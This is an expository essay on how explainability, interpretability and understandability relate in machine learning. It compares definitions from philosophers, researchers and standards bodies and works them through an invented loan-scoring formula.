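# Explanations as a means to interpretability in machine learning: how explainability, interpretability and understandability are related

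## Models, decisions and the basic terms

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model or one of its decisions. Explainability is the ability of a system, or of the people who run it, to supply explanations. An explanation is information about a model or decision, given to someone in answer to a question such as "why?". Understandability is how easily a particular person can grasp an explanation or model. The subject matters because banks, courts and employers use machine learning to make decisions about people, and often nobody involved can follow how a model got from a person's details to the result.

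These working definitions are all disputed. The definition of interpretability is close to the one in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019), which compares the explanations that computer scientists produce with what philosophers and social scientists mean by "explanation". On one influential view, explanations are tools for achieving interpretability. Other writers distinguish the terms differently or not at all. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) treats interpretability and explainability together, on the ground that neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on a systematic distinction.

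### What a trained model is

Beisbart and Räz contrast conventional programs, which follow rules that programmers wrote, with machine learning, in which programmers specify only how the program learns to make predictions. In supervised learning, the dominant form, programmers supply past cases with the right answer for each, such as loan applications with a record of who repaid. A training procedure then adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs come close to those answers. After training, the parameters no longer change, so the model is a fixed function, a rule that assigns an output to every input.

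The model's function is fixed only until someone trains it further. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that some models keep changing after release, so a test result describes an earlier version than the one in use. An explanation can become outdated for the same reason.

Take an invented loan model. It has two inputs, the applicant's income and the applicant's debt, both in thousands of euros, with debt somewhere between 0 and 10. Its output is a score:

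score = income × (10 − debt)

The bank approves every application that scores 300 or more. One applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 4. The score is 40 × 6 = 240, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant sees only the refusal.

Anyone who can read a formula this short can see the model's true rule, so to them the model is not a black box. It is still a useful stand-in for one because readers can check any explanation of the refusal against what the model computes, which is hard to do with a real black box.

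### Why some models are black boxes

A model is a black box if a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt distinguishes two reasons for this. The observer may have no access to the model's internals, or may have access but find them too complex to understand. The loan applicant has the first problem, which the bank could solve by publishing the formula.

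Publishing a model's parameters does not make the model less complex. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI put all 2.8 trillion parameters of its language model Kimi K3 online for anyone to download, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Someone reading one parameter a second would need almost 90,000 years to read them all, and would probably still understand little about the model.

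A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units called neurons. The first layer takes in the input, the hidden layers process it, and the last layer delivers the prediction. Beisbart and Räz observe that even scientists who know all of a network's parameters do not understand its dynamics, because so many neurons interact that their activity is hard to match to features a person would recognise in the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same difficulty in current general-purpose systems: they spread information across many neurons, which makes it hard to isolate the parts responsible for a given behaviour, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output.

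Watching a model's outputs does not solve this problem because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two models with identical behaviour can perform very different computations. One may rely on features that will hold up in new situations, and the other on a shortcut that happens to work on the test cases. The loan model has a harmless version of the problem. A bank could replace the formula with a table listing the score for every combination of income and debt, and no applicant could tell from the decisions whether the system multiplied numbers or looked up the score.

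### What there is to explain

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and what someone offers to explain it the explanans. *The Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), which gave the terms their standard definition, defines the explanandum as the sentence describing the phenomenon, "not that phenomenon itself". This matters here because different sentences about the same events can call for different explanations. "The applicant scored 240", "the bank refused the applicant" and "the bank refused this applicant and approved the neighbour" may all describe the same afternoon at the bank, but explaining the last requires facts about the neighbour.

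Hempel and Oppenheim also had a theory of what makes an explanation sound. The explanans must be true and contain at least one general law, and the explanandum must follow from it logically. The loan refusal fits this theory if the bank's rule counts as a general law, because the refusal follows with certainty from the formula, the threshold of 300, an income of 40 and a debt of 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reviews philosophers' later counterexamples to the theory, but the terms "explanans" and "explanandum" do not depend on it.

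In machine learning, the explanandum (the thing being explained) is usually a single decision, such as why a bank refused an applicant; the whole model, such as how the bank scores applicants in general; or the training procedure, such as how the bank's software arrived at its scoring formula from records of past loans. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, divides the field this way and notes that someone can understand the training procedure without understanding either the model it produced or any of that model's predictions. In a related area, researchers study which training examples are responsible for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues include this work in their survey but point out that many of its methods attribute behaviour to the data alone and ignore the model's internal computation.

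A "global" explanation covers the whole model, while a "local" one covers a single decision or a small region of inputs around it. For the refused applicant, each thousand euros less debt would add 40 points to the score. This local explanation is correct, but it fails for someone with an income of 80, for whom the same reduction would add 80 points. The formula itself is global because it covers both people. Local explanations have the advantage of being less demanding, since, as Mittelstadt notes, explaining a particular output does not strictly require understanding every relationship and weight inside the model.

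### Three kinds of transparency

A transparent model is one whose workings a person can inspect and follow. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) divides approaches to interpretability into transparency, which answers "how does the model work?", and post-hoc explanation, which answers "what else can the model tell me?". Much of the later literature uses this division, though not always the same terms. Mittelstadt, for example, uses "transparency" only for information about how people design, test and govern a system.

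Lipton then breaks transparency into three kinds, according to what the person understands.

**Simulatability** concerns the entire model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The loan model is easily simulatable because it requires only one subtraction, one multiplication and a comparison with 300. People may disagree about what counts as reasonable time, but not by much, because human patience and memory are limited. Honegger suggests that a person of normal cognition could simulate a linear regression with two variables or a decision tree two questions deep.

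Decision trees, which sort cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, complicate this test. A tree twenty questions deep can have more than a million end points, too many for anyone to hold in mind, but any single decision takes only twenty steps to check. Lipton therefore allows for two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed for a single prediction. A sufficiently long rule list is harder to follow than a small neural network, so the test also undermines the common assumption that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature while neural networks are not.

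**Decomposability** requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that a person can grasp. Income and debt meet this requirement, as do the 10, which works as a ceiling on debt, and 10 minus debt, which is the room left under that ceiling. The score is harder to give a meaning to, since multiplying thousands of euros by thousands of euros gives a quantity that corresponds to nothing in an applicant's life. If the bank replaced debt with an anonymous "feature 17", blended from forty account records, the model would no longer be decomposable. It would still be simulatable, because the arithmetic would be just as easy.

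Even when part of a model has an obvious meaning, it can mislead. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu risk. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. If it lacks them, and frail people catch flu and get vaccinated more often, vaccination will appear to raise flu risk. It would be a mistake to read that weight as a fact about vaccines.

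**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training method. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on a new dataset. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, works very well, but Lipton notes that nobody can guarantee in advance that it will work on a new problem. This kind of transparency is independent of the other two. A linear model with ten thousand inputs has a well-understood training method but is far too big to simulate. The loan formula is easy to follow, but a reader can't tell from it how the bank arrived at it or whether next year's data would produce a similar one.

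People, Lipton adds, have none of these forms of transparency. When they explain their decisions, they do it after the fact.

### Explanations after the fact

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model is trained. It may be a sentence in ordinary language, an image with the influential regions marked, a simpler model fitted around one decision, or a set of similar cases ("this tumour is classified as malignant because, to the model, it resembles these others"). Developers can keep their most accurate model, however opaque, and explain it later, but the explanation can differ from what the model actually does.

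Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its recipient. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, one component of a system makes the decision and another, trained on explanations written by people, generates a text to accompany it. The second component learns to write what a human would find natural, and nothing guarantees that its text matches the first component's computation. When a judge relies on an explanation to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome.

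If the bank said "we refused you because of your missed payments", the explanation would be plausible, since most people would accept it, but it would be false because the formula contains no payment history. Few real cases are so clear-cut, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. More recent work often adds a further measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), for example, lists faithfulness, plausibility and utility, which is whether the explanation helps people do what they were trying to do.

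### Three answers to one refusal

Suppose the applicant asks the bank, "Why did you refuse me?" Here are three possible replies.

- **The formula.** "We multiply your income by 10 minus your debt. That gives 240, and we approve from 300."
- **A ranking.** "Your debt mattered most, and your income came second."
- **A change.** "With a debt of 2,500 euros instead of 4,000, you would have had the loan."

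Each explanation can be faithful to the model. The ranking is correct if the bank compares equal sums of money, because cutting debt by 1,000 euros adds 40 points, while raising income by 1,000 euros adds only 6. The change is also correct, because cutting debt by 7,500 euros adds exactly 300 points (40 × 7.5).

The applicant still learns different things from the three replies. The formula contains the most information, because the applicant could derive the other two replies from it, for this case or any other, but the applicant has to do the algebra. The ranking shows which factors matter most but not how far short the application fell. Its order also depends on how the bank compares changes, which the ranking doesn't show. If the bank compared changes of one per cent, income would come first, with 2.4 points against 1.6. The suggested change gives a definite target, but it omits that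 an income of 50 would have worked just as well and that how much paying off debt helps depends on income.

So the bank cannot use faithfulness to decide which reply to give. An applicant who plans to reapply next year can act on the third reply immediately. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment would be helped more by the formula, which shows that the score uses only income and debt.

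## Explanation as the means and interpretability as the end

On the means-end view, an explanation is a tool for understanding a model or its decision. A good explanation must therefore help someone understand, as well as be faithful to the model. The bank should choose whichever of the three replies best helps the applicant understand the refusal.

### Where the view comes from

Honegger states this view most plainly in a master's thesis, calling interpretability "the end-goal that we want to achieve" and explanations "tools to get us there". Honegger wrote the thesis with a German data science company whose clients wanted very accurate models that they could also understand. Many methods for producing explanations already existed, but nobody agreed on how to compare them. If explanations are tools, we can at least start by asking how well each one helps make a model interpretable.

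Honegger took the definitions behind this view from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things to one another. Miller defines interpretability as how well an observer can understand what caused a decision, a definition borrowed from Biran and Cotton. He defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Interpretability is therefore a degree of understanding, which an explanation from another party can increase. The applicant already understands the refusal to some degree, perhaps very little, before the bank says anything, and the explanation should increase that understanding.

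Miller adds that "explanation" can also mean a process, in which someone works out the causes of an event, selects a few of them, and passes these on to another person. The goal of passing them on is usually to give that person enough information to understand the causes. This is close to the means-end view, although Miller does not put it in terms of tools.

Mittelstadt and colleagues, drawing on Miller, define interpretability as the degree to which people can comprehend a model or decision. They use "explanation" for the many ways of exchanging information about a model or decision with stakeholders. They make the same distinction as Honegger but don't use the word "tools". They come closest when they call simplified models a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, which makes the simplified model a tool for building explanations. They still judge explanations by their effect on people,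 since one of their main questions is whether current explanations are useful to the people affected by the decisions.

Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso (2019) repeat Honegger's wording almost exactly, citing the thesis, in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, a survey of the field. Like Miller, they use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. This usage is consistent, because explainability is not the same as an explanation, but with only one concept, it is hard to describe a system that supplies explanations its users cannot understand. For example, a bank that can send every applicant its formula has explainability, in the sense that it can supply explanations, but its decisions are not interpretable to applicants who cannot read a formula. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for bringing different explanation methods into one framework, separates the two terms. It defines explainability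 as the capacity to construct and communicate an account, and interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding.

### What the view implies

Hempel and Oppenheim consider an explanation sound if it meets their logical and factual conditions, whether or not anybody understands it. The means-end view treats explanations as tools, so even a true and complete explanation fails if it does not improve the recipient's understanding. Miller makes a similar point about causes. Much research on explainable AI extracts and displays the chain of causes behind a decision, but most lay users could not interpret such a chain however well a designer presented it. Miller therefore denies that displaying the chain counts as explaining the decision. The means-end view does not need to be so strict, because it can call the display an explanation that failed.

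Recipients can't always tell when an explanation has failed. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, stresses that grasping a model is more than a feeling of understanding, because people must be able to teach it to others and check whether they have it. Räz takes two signs of grasp from earlier philosophers: a person can work out what would happen if the inputs changed, or can foresee roughly how the model will behave without calculating. An applicant who hears "your debt mattered most" may feel well informed. But if a friend asks whether paying off 1,000 euros would have been enough, the applicant can only guess. (It would not have been, since 40 × 7 is 280.)

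Whether an explanation succeeds also depends on who receives it. Honegger observes that one person may be practised at inverting matrices and another at reading financial charts, so what is clear to one may mean nothing to the other. Carvalho and colleagues connect this to a disagreement among philosophers over whether an explanation is the correct answer to a why-question regardless of audience, as non-pragmatic theories hold, or a good answer for a particular audience, as pragmatic theories hold. They prefer pragmatic theories for AI because the demand for explanations comes largely from users' legitimate expectations.

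They add that the goal is to make the audience understand the reasoning behind a decision, not to find the most correct answer. This is misleading if it suggests that a bank could help people understand its decision by giving a less truthful explanation. Someone who believes a false account of why the bank refused a loan doesn't understand the refusal. The bank should consider its audience when choosing which truths to tell and how to express them.

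In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) starts from the principle in the theory of knowledge that, given an end, people ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that end. The end depends on both who is asking and what they want explained, so knowing the audience isn't enough. A loan applicant with no technical training who asks about a refusal has little use for a detailed account of the system's internal processes. An applicant interested in machine learning might ask both why the bank refused the loan and how the system works, and would need a different answer to each question. The more exactly someone states the end, the fewer explanations will serve it. A rule that systems must be "transparent", with no mention of to whom or about what, gives no way of telling whether an explanation is suitable. Buchholz finds this fault in the EU's data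 protection regulation and its draft AI Act.

Buchholz first treats the explanation as an end in itself and the software that produces it as the means. He then extends the account to treat the explanation as a means to understanding or interpretability, and to practical goals such as contesting a decision. The same thing can therefore be both an end and a means to a further end. A loan applicant, for example, may want to understand a refusal only to get the loan next year. Räz defends interpretability as a goal in its own right against the philosopher Krishnan, who questioned whether it is an important problem in itself. The means-end view is compatible with either position, because it requires only that explanations are for interpretability.

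The bank may have a different end from the applicant. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that an explainer may want to create trust while the recipient wants to understand, and that an explainer could choose an explanation that discourages people from contesting a decision. Suppose the bank mentions only the applicant's income, and the applicant accepts this and doesn't contest the decision. The explanation has served the bank's end and may also satisfy the applicant, but on the means-end view it has failed if the applicant still does not understand how debt affected the decision.

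Interpretability comes in degrees, so an explanation can also succeed partly. An applicant who learns only that the score was 240 and the threshold is 300 knows how far the application fell short but not what to do about it. Räz doubts, however, that all degrees of interpretability fit on a single scale. A model becomes harder to grasp as it gets larger, as it gets more inputs, as its response to a single input becomes less linear, and as its inputs interact in more complicated ways. The loan formula has only two inputs, but the effect of debt depends on income. A linear model with twelve inputs has no such interactions but has many more inputs to keep track of. It would be hard to say which is more interpretable overall.

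Finally, there can be more than one means to interpretability. Miller calls explanation "one mode" of reaching understanding and mentions another, making decisions that are easier to understand from the start. Carvalho and colleagues likewise describe two broad ways to achieve interpretability: building models that are interpretable by nature, and applying explanation methods to models that are not. So a bank that wants interpretable decisions may not need explanation software, because it could use a simpler model. Honegger, by contrast, calls explanations "the necessary means" to interpretability. That can be right only if a simple model also counts as an explanation, as it does for Honegger.

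### Models that serve as their own explanation

One of Honegger's examples is a small decision tree for mortgage applications. It first checks whether the applicant earns at least 80,000 a year. If so, a deposit of 10 per cent of the house price is enough. If not, the applicant needs 35 per cent. Someone who earns 60,000 and offers 30 per cent can see from the tree why the bank refused and that 35 per cent would have been enough. The tree itself explains the decision, so no separate explanation method is needed.

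The great advantage of such models is faithfulness. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, describes models that "provide their own explanations" and notes that these explanations are faithful to what the models compute. An explanation from a second, approximate model is not guaranteed to be faithful.

"Tool" may no longer be the right word. A tool is usually separate from the thing it works on, but here the model seems to be both what people want to understand and their means of understanding it. This is not a problem for a single decision. The applicant wants to understand the refusal, and the tree explains it, together with the applicant's income and deposit. But the tree does not explain itself, since nothing in it shows why the bank asks for 35 per cent and not 30.

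The problem is harder if someone wants to understand the whole model. Räz analyses how people grasp an entire function, as opposed to single predictions. They grasp linear models and trees in different ways. A linear model's equation shows that each input contributes separately. The same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so anyone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. People can't infer how one branch of a tree behaves from another, so they have to start with the whole tree, see how it divides applicants into groups, and then look up the result for each group.

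In both cases, Räz argues, people grasp the function through the form in which someone has written or drawn it. The same function can have many such forms, and some are much easier to follow than others. The bank's loan rule, for example, can also take the form of a table:

| Debt (thousands of euros) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest income the bank approves (thousands of euros) | 30 | 37.5 | 50 | 75 | 150 |

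The table makes it obvious that additional debt matters more when an applicant already has more debt. Going from no debt to 2,000 euros raises the income an applicant needs by 7,500 euros, while going from 6,000 to 8,000 raises it by 75,000. The formula implies this too, but many people would not notice it there. Both show the same function, so the difference in understanding must come from the presentation. "Tool" is a reasonable word for a formula, table or drawing that someone uses to grasp a function, even if the function is simple.

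Tools of this kind can fail too. Honegger also gives a linear model that predicts exam results in per cent:

result = 10 + 1.5 × hours of preparation + 5 × mood

Preparation runs from 0 to 50 hours and mood from 0 to 5, so preparation can change the result by up to 75 points and mood by at most 25. A reader might still conclude that mood matters more, because its coefficient is 5 and preparation's is 1.5. The model is easy to misread even though all of it is visible. A more careful reader could find a flaw in the model itself, which predicts a result of 110 per cent for a student with 50 hours of preparation and a mood of 5.

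Simple models also fit the means-end view less well because people can understand them without being given an explanation. An analyst at the bank can understand the loan formula by reading it. The formula is a model, and it becomes an explanation when the bank sends it to an applicant who asked why the bank made its decision. In a 2019 book chapter, Miller describes the aim as a person being able to construct an explanation of why a system made its decision. Miller notes that most researchers write programs that supply explicit explanations so that people need not construct their own, but some try to make the decisions simpler. An explanation that the analyst constructs is a result of understanding the model, and it becomes a means of understanding for the applicant who receives it.

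It therefore seems better to follow Miller and treat simple models as a separate route to interpretability than to follow Honegger and call them explanations. If everything that leads to understanding counts as an explanation, then interpretability requires explanations by definition. But knowing this would not help the bank decide whether to simplify its model or keep a complex one and explain it afterwards.

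### Three conditions on an explanation

Honegger adopts three goals from Rüping (2006). Accuracy, roughly the same as faithfulness, requires a real connection between the explanation and the model's prediction. Understandability means that the explanation has a form the observer can understand. Efficiency concerns how long the observer needs to grasp it. Rüping presented these as goals of interpretability, but they work better as conditions on the explanation, since they describe its properties.

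Honegger also wants explanations to be accurate to the data, which is a different requirement from accurately explaining a decision. If the bank's formula turns away people who would have repaid, the formula is poor, but it still accurately explains why the bank refused them.

In the loan model, an explanation can fail any one of the conditions while meeting the others. Suppose the bank writes, "You earn less than 50,000 euros, and we lend to everyone who earns at least that." Anyone can understand this within seconds, and 50,000 is the lowest income that would have been enough with this applicant's debt. But the explanation is inaccurate because the bank also considers debt. If the applicant's income rises to 50,000 and their debt rises to 5,000, the score will be 250 and the bank will refuse again.

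Or suppose the bank writes, "The base-10 logarithms of your income and of 10 minus your debt add up to 2.38, and we require about 2.48." This is accurate, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers, and a mathematician would understand it quickly. But it is not understandable to an applicant who never learned about logarithms. It is also inefficient for that applicant, because no amount of time spent reading it would be enough. Efficiency is therefore a separate condition from understandability only if it is measured on people who can follow the explanation.

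The bank's explanation would fail on efficiency alone if it were a list of outcomes for every income up to 100,000 euros and every debt up to 10,000, in steps of 100 euros. The list would have just over 100,000 lines, such as "income 40,000, debt 4,000: refused". Every line would be true and easy to understand, and a patient reader could eventually work out the rule, but reading the list at one line a second would take 28 hours. Honegger includes efficiency because, with unlimited time, almost any model would count as interpretable.

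The three conditions often conflict. Carvalho and colleagues report, following Rüping, that explanations tend to become less understandable as they become more accurate, whereas understandable explanations are usually quick to grasp. For example, if the bank printed the table of lowest incomes on a card and rounded every figure up to the next thousand, the card would be easier to remember but slightly wrong. It would list 38,000 euros as the lowest income for a debt of 2,000, although the bank would approve someone who earns 37,600. But the conflict isn't inevitable, since the original formula is exactly as accurate as the version with logarithms and far more people can understand it.

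Accuracy also differs from the other two conditions because it does not depend on the recipient. The bank can check whether a reply is accurate by comparing it with the formula, but it has to test the reply on people like the applicant to find out whether they understand it and how long that takes.

An explanation that meets all three of Rüping's conditions may still not be what the recipient needs. The ranking of debt above income, for example, can meet them but be of little use to an applicant who wants to know how much debt to pay off. So the conditions have to be combined with Buchholz's requirement that someone first specify what the recipient wants explained.

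## Rival definitions of explainability and interpretability

On the means-end view, explanations serve interpretability. Other writers start from a different term, and some reverse the relationship. The number of terms in use is part of the problem. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, list 17 that researchers often use interchangeably, including "intelligibility" and "sensemaking". They also criticize many definitions as circular, such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it".

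We can see what the main definitions imply by applying each to two models. One is the loan formula, income × (10 − debt), which the bank has shown to an applicant who can do the arithmetic. The other is a large neural network that a second bank uses for the same kind of decision. The second bank has published all the network's parameters, but nobody can make sense of them. This bank also uses separate software to tell refused applicants how much less debt would have got them the loan. We assume that the software's statements are true of the network and that applicants understand them.

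### Understanding as the basic concept

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call understandability "the most essential concept" in the field and relate the other terms to it. They define interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model, how much it makes sense to a human observer, which comes from its design. Explainability is an active characteristic and refers to the details and reasons a model produces to make its functioning clear to a certain audience. By these definitions, the second bank's network is not interpretable, but the software makes it explainable.

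Their survey is somewhat inconsistent, since its glossary also defines interpretability as the ability to explain something, or provide its meaning, in terms a human can understand. By that definition, the software would also make the network interpretable.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defines the terms more systematically, relative to a stakeholder such as a developer or an applicant. A model is interpretable to a stakeholder if and only if that person can understand it to a sufficient degree. Fleisher defines "transparent" the same way. A model is explainable to a stakeholder if and only if it comes with an explanation method whose output puts that person in a position to understand why the system made its decision. Fleisher hopes these definitions will answer Krishnan, who doubts that the terms are worth defining.

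One advantage of these definitions is that they treat several kinds of black box as the same problem. An applicant who has never seen the formula, an applicant who cannot read formulas and an engineer looking at the network's parameters all lack understanding, for different reasons. The definitions also require anyone who calls a model interpretable or explainable to say to whom.

But Fleisher's definition of explainability is far from ordinary usage. The explanation methods Fleisher has in mind use a second, simpler model to explain a black box. The loan formula has no such method attached, so on a literal reading it is not explainable, even though the applicant can use it to work out exactly why the bank refused. The network is explainable if the second bank's software counts as such a method. Fleisher may not mind that the formula fails the definition, because nobody needs a second model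 to explain it.

### Interpretability before explainability

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability in terms of a model's structure, as the ability to understand, or at least approximate, how the model gets from input to output. It defines explainability as the ability to connect this interpretation to existing knowledge of the subject.

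Astrophysicists, for example, use formulas for how the density of dark matter varies within the halos it forms. They know how each parameter affects the curve but cannot explain why the curve has that shape. Such a formula is interpretable but not fully explainable. The same is true of the loan formula. Lenders can explain why the score rises with income and falls with debt, because both fit what they know about repayment. But that knowledge doesn't explain why the bank multiplies the two quantities, or why an applicant with a debt of 10,000 euros can never get a loan, however high their income.

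Gambhir and colleagues write that in many cases "the goal of interpretability is explainability". This reverses the view that explanations are a means to interpretability. They also hold that, in general, a model must be interpretable to be explainable, because people have to identify some feature of a model before they can connect it to anything they know.

This claim excludes very little if probing a model counts as interpreting it. Physicists sometimes train a network to imitate a slow simulation. The network's inner workings remain opaque, but Gambhir and colleagues call it explainable as long as physicists understand, in terms of the physics, where it works and where it fails. Such a network seems to be a counterexample, but they answer that physicists have partly interpreted it by probing how it responds to noise and to extreme cases. By that standard, any model that people can query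 is interpretable to some degree.

They don't apply this standard consistently either. They class proprietary language models as neither interpretable nor explainable, saying that users have no access to them. But users can usually send such a model as many questions as they like and study the answers, which is the same kind of probing that made the imitation network partly interpretable.

### Explainability as the umbrella term

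In September 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification, TS 6254, that uses "explainability" for the whole subject. ISO/IEC (2025) defines it as a property that lets a particular audience understand why an AI system behaves as it does. According to a note, explainability methods can enable interpretations as well as produce explanations. A single broad term is practical because the specification is supposed to help organisations comply with regulations whichever word the regulations use.

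A draft of the specification, ISO/IEC's *ISO IEC DTS 6254*, defines an explanation as the result of expressing reasons in a way that humans can understand, and an interpretation as the result of a human understanding them. People can reach an interpretation through an explanation or directly from observation. The applicant who reads the loan formula therefore has an interpretation without an explanation, and the formula is explainable because it makes this interpretation possible. In this scheme, any system that is interpretable to an audience is also explainable to it.

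The specification also names the two kinds of black box that Mittelstadt distinguishes. People can obtain only the outputs of a "closed box". An "opaque box" does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form, and according to the draft, millions of parameters would not usually count as intelligible. The second bank's network is therefore opaque but not closed.

Worryingly, the draft allows an explanation to express either a "rationale", which is what the system based its decision on, or a "justification", which is information sufficient for choosing that decision whether or not the system used it. Suppose the refused applicant has missed several payments, and the bank's letter says that missed payments are sufficient grounds for refusal. The formula ignores payment history, so the missed payments aren't why the bank refused, but the letter could still count as an explanation under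 the draft.

An earlier official document, from the US standards institute NIST (2021), uses the words differently again, treating interpretability and explainability as distinct requirements. Interpretation means relating a model's output to the purpose of the system and to the goals, values and preferences of its users. An applicant who learns that their score of 240 is 60 points short of a loan has interpreted it in this sense, even without having seen the formula, but hardly at all in the sense used by Gambhir and colleagues.

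### Making sense and conveying sense

*GFGE* borrows two terms from knowledge management research. Interpretation is "sense-reading", making sense of information, and explanation is "sense-giving", conveying that sense to someone else. An analyst at the bank first makes sense of the data, the model and its output, then selects some of the findings and explains them to the applicant. The applicant has to make sense of the explanation with different background knowledge from the analyst's, and may not get the sense the analyst meant to convey.

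This makes it possible to distinguish the interpretability of a model from the interpretability of an explanation. The network's parameters mean almost nothing to the applicant, but "you needed 1,500 euros less debt" is easy to understand. (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher use "interpretation" for something else, turning one explanation into an easier one.)

Neither term is primary here, because interpretation happens both before and after explanation. This helps reconcile the means-end view with its reversal. The physicists are thinking of the analyst, who must make sense of a model before explaining it, while Honegger is thinking of the recipient, who understands the model better after an explanation. *GFGE* rules out treating the output of explanation software as an interpretation, because the software extracts candidate evidence that a person still has to make sense of.

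### Complements or synonyms

*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) challenges the common belief that a developer who has either interpretability or explainability doesn't need the other. For Leblanc, interpretability depends on how well a given person can understand a model's decision process from the model alone. Explainability refers to methods that reveal otherwise hidden information about that process.

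Leblanc argues that explainability and interpretability make up for each other's weaknesses. The loan formula does not show how much debt the applicant should pay off. An explanation can supply the target of 2,500 euros, and the applicant can use the formula to confirm it.

Even a very simple model leaves out a lot about the data it was fitted to. Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look completely different when plotted but have almost the same best-fit line. Someone who sees only the line can't tell which dataset it came from.

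Black boxes have the opposite problem, because people have to trust explanations they can't check against the model. Leblanc cites an experiment in which researchers trained one network to recognise handwritten digits using the correct labels and another using random labels. They then produced images marking the regions that most affected each network's output. The images were similar, although the second network could not have learned what the digits looked like. Anyone who saw only the images could conclude that both networks had learned to recognise a zero.

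Leblanc goes too far in calling explanations "necessarily wrong". Leblanc argues that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the model. That may be true of a simpler model substituted for the whole network. But the statement that 1,500 euros less debt would have been enough for approval can be exactly true while omitting nearly everything else about the network. The bank can check this by entering the lower debt and seeing whether the network approves.

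Many writers, including Miller, treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, first describes how their meanings differ and then uses them "loosely and interchangeably". Ordinary usage seems similarly mixed. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia. Seven agreed that the terms are interchangeable, but ten said that interpretability refers to understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, so at least two must have said both.

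Treating "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms is harmless in a paper that needs only one concept, but it is a problem for any claim about how the two are related. For instance, Leblanc's thesis that they complement each other would make no sense if the words meant the same thing.

### Where the verdicts differ

The table shows what each ordering implies for the two models. The explanation software is part of the second case.

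| Ordering | Loan formula | Large network with explanation software |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability first: Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Interpretable and explainable | Not interpretable, but explainable |
| Understandability first: Fleisher | Interpretable; literally not explainable, since it has no explanation method | Not interpretable, but explainable |
| Interpretability first: Gambhir and colleagues | Interpretable, but only partly explainable | Barely interpretable; explainable only where people can connect its behaviour to knowledge of lending |
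| Explainability as umbrella: ISO/IEC | Explainable, because its structure is intelligible | Opaque, but explainable if the software helps applicants comprehend the reasons |
| Making and conveying sense: *GFGE* | Interpretable to anyone who can follow it; explainable if someone can give an account of its results | Model hardly interpretable; results explainable |
| Complements: Leblanc | Interpretable, and more informative with explanations | Black box; explainable, but hard to verify |
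| Synonyms | Both | Both, if explaining single decisions is enough; neither, if the word means transparency |

Everyone who separates the terms would call the formula interpretable to this applicant and the network hardly interpretable. They disagree mostly about what "explainable" adds. Fleisher's definition makes the network explainable and, taken literally, excludes the formula. The physicists would call the formula more explainable than the network, unless people can learn a good deal about the network by probing it.

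Many of these disagreements are only about what words mean. We can test this by replacing each disputed word with its definition and checking whether the two sides still contradict each other. Honegger's claim becomes that information about a model helps people understand it. This is compatible with the physicists' claim, which becomes that people have to understand something about how a model works before they can connect it to what they know about physics.

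Even a verbal disagreement can matter if the word appears in a law. Under Fleisher's literal definition, a rule that allowed only "explainable" models would permit the second bank's network and prohibit the loan formula. Regulators probably wouldn't want that. Two of the disagreements are more than verbal, since they remain even when everyone defines their terms.

### Whether interpretability belongs to the model alone

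Gambhir and colleagues call interpretability primarily a feature of a model's form. They point out that Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant. But in the same review they also call interpretability subjective, because the designer or user decides what they can interpret.

Other researchers define interpretability relative to a person. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) compares two ways of reaching an answer. In the first, the model computes an output, which is then translated into human terms. In the second, the input is translated into human terms and a person infers the answer from it. If the two answers agree for every possible input, the model is completely interpretable to that person. Otherwise it is interpretable to some degree.

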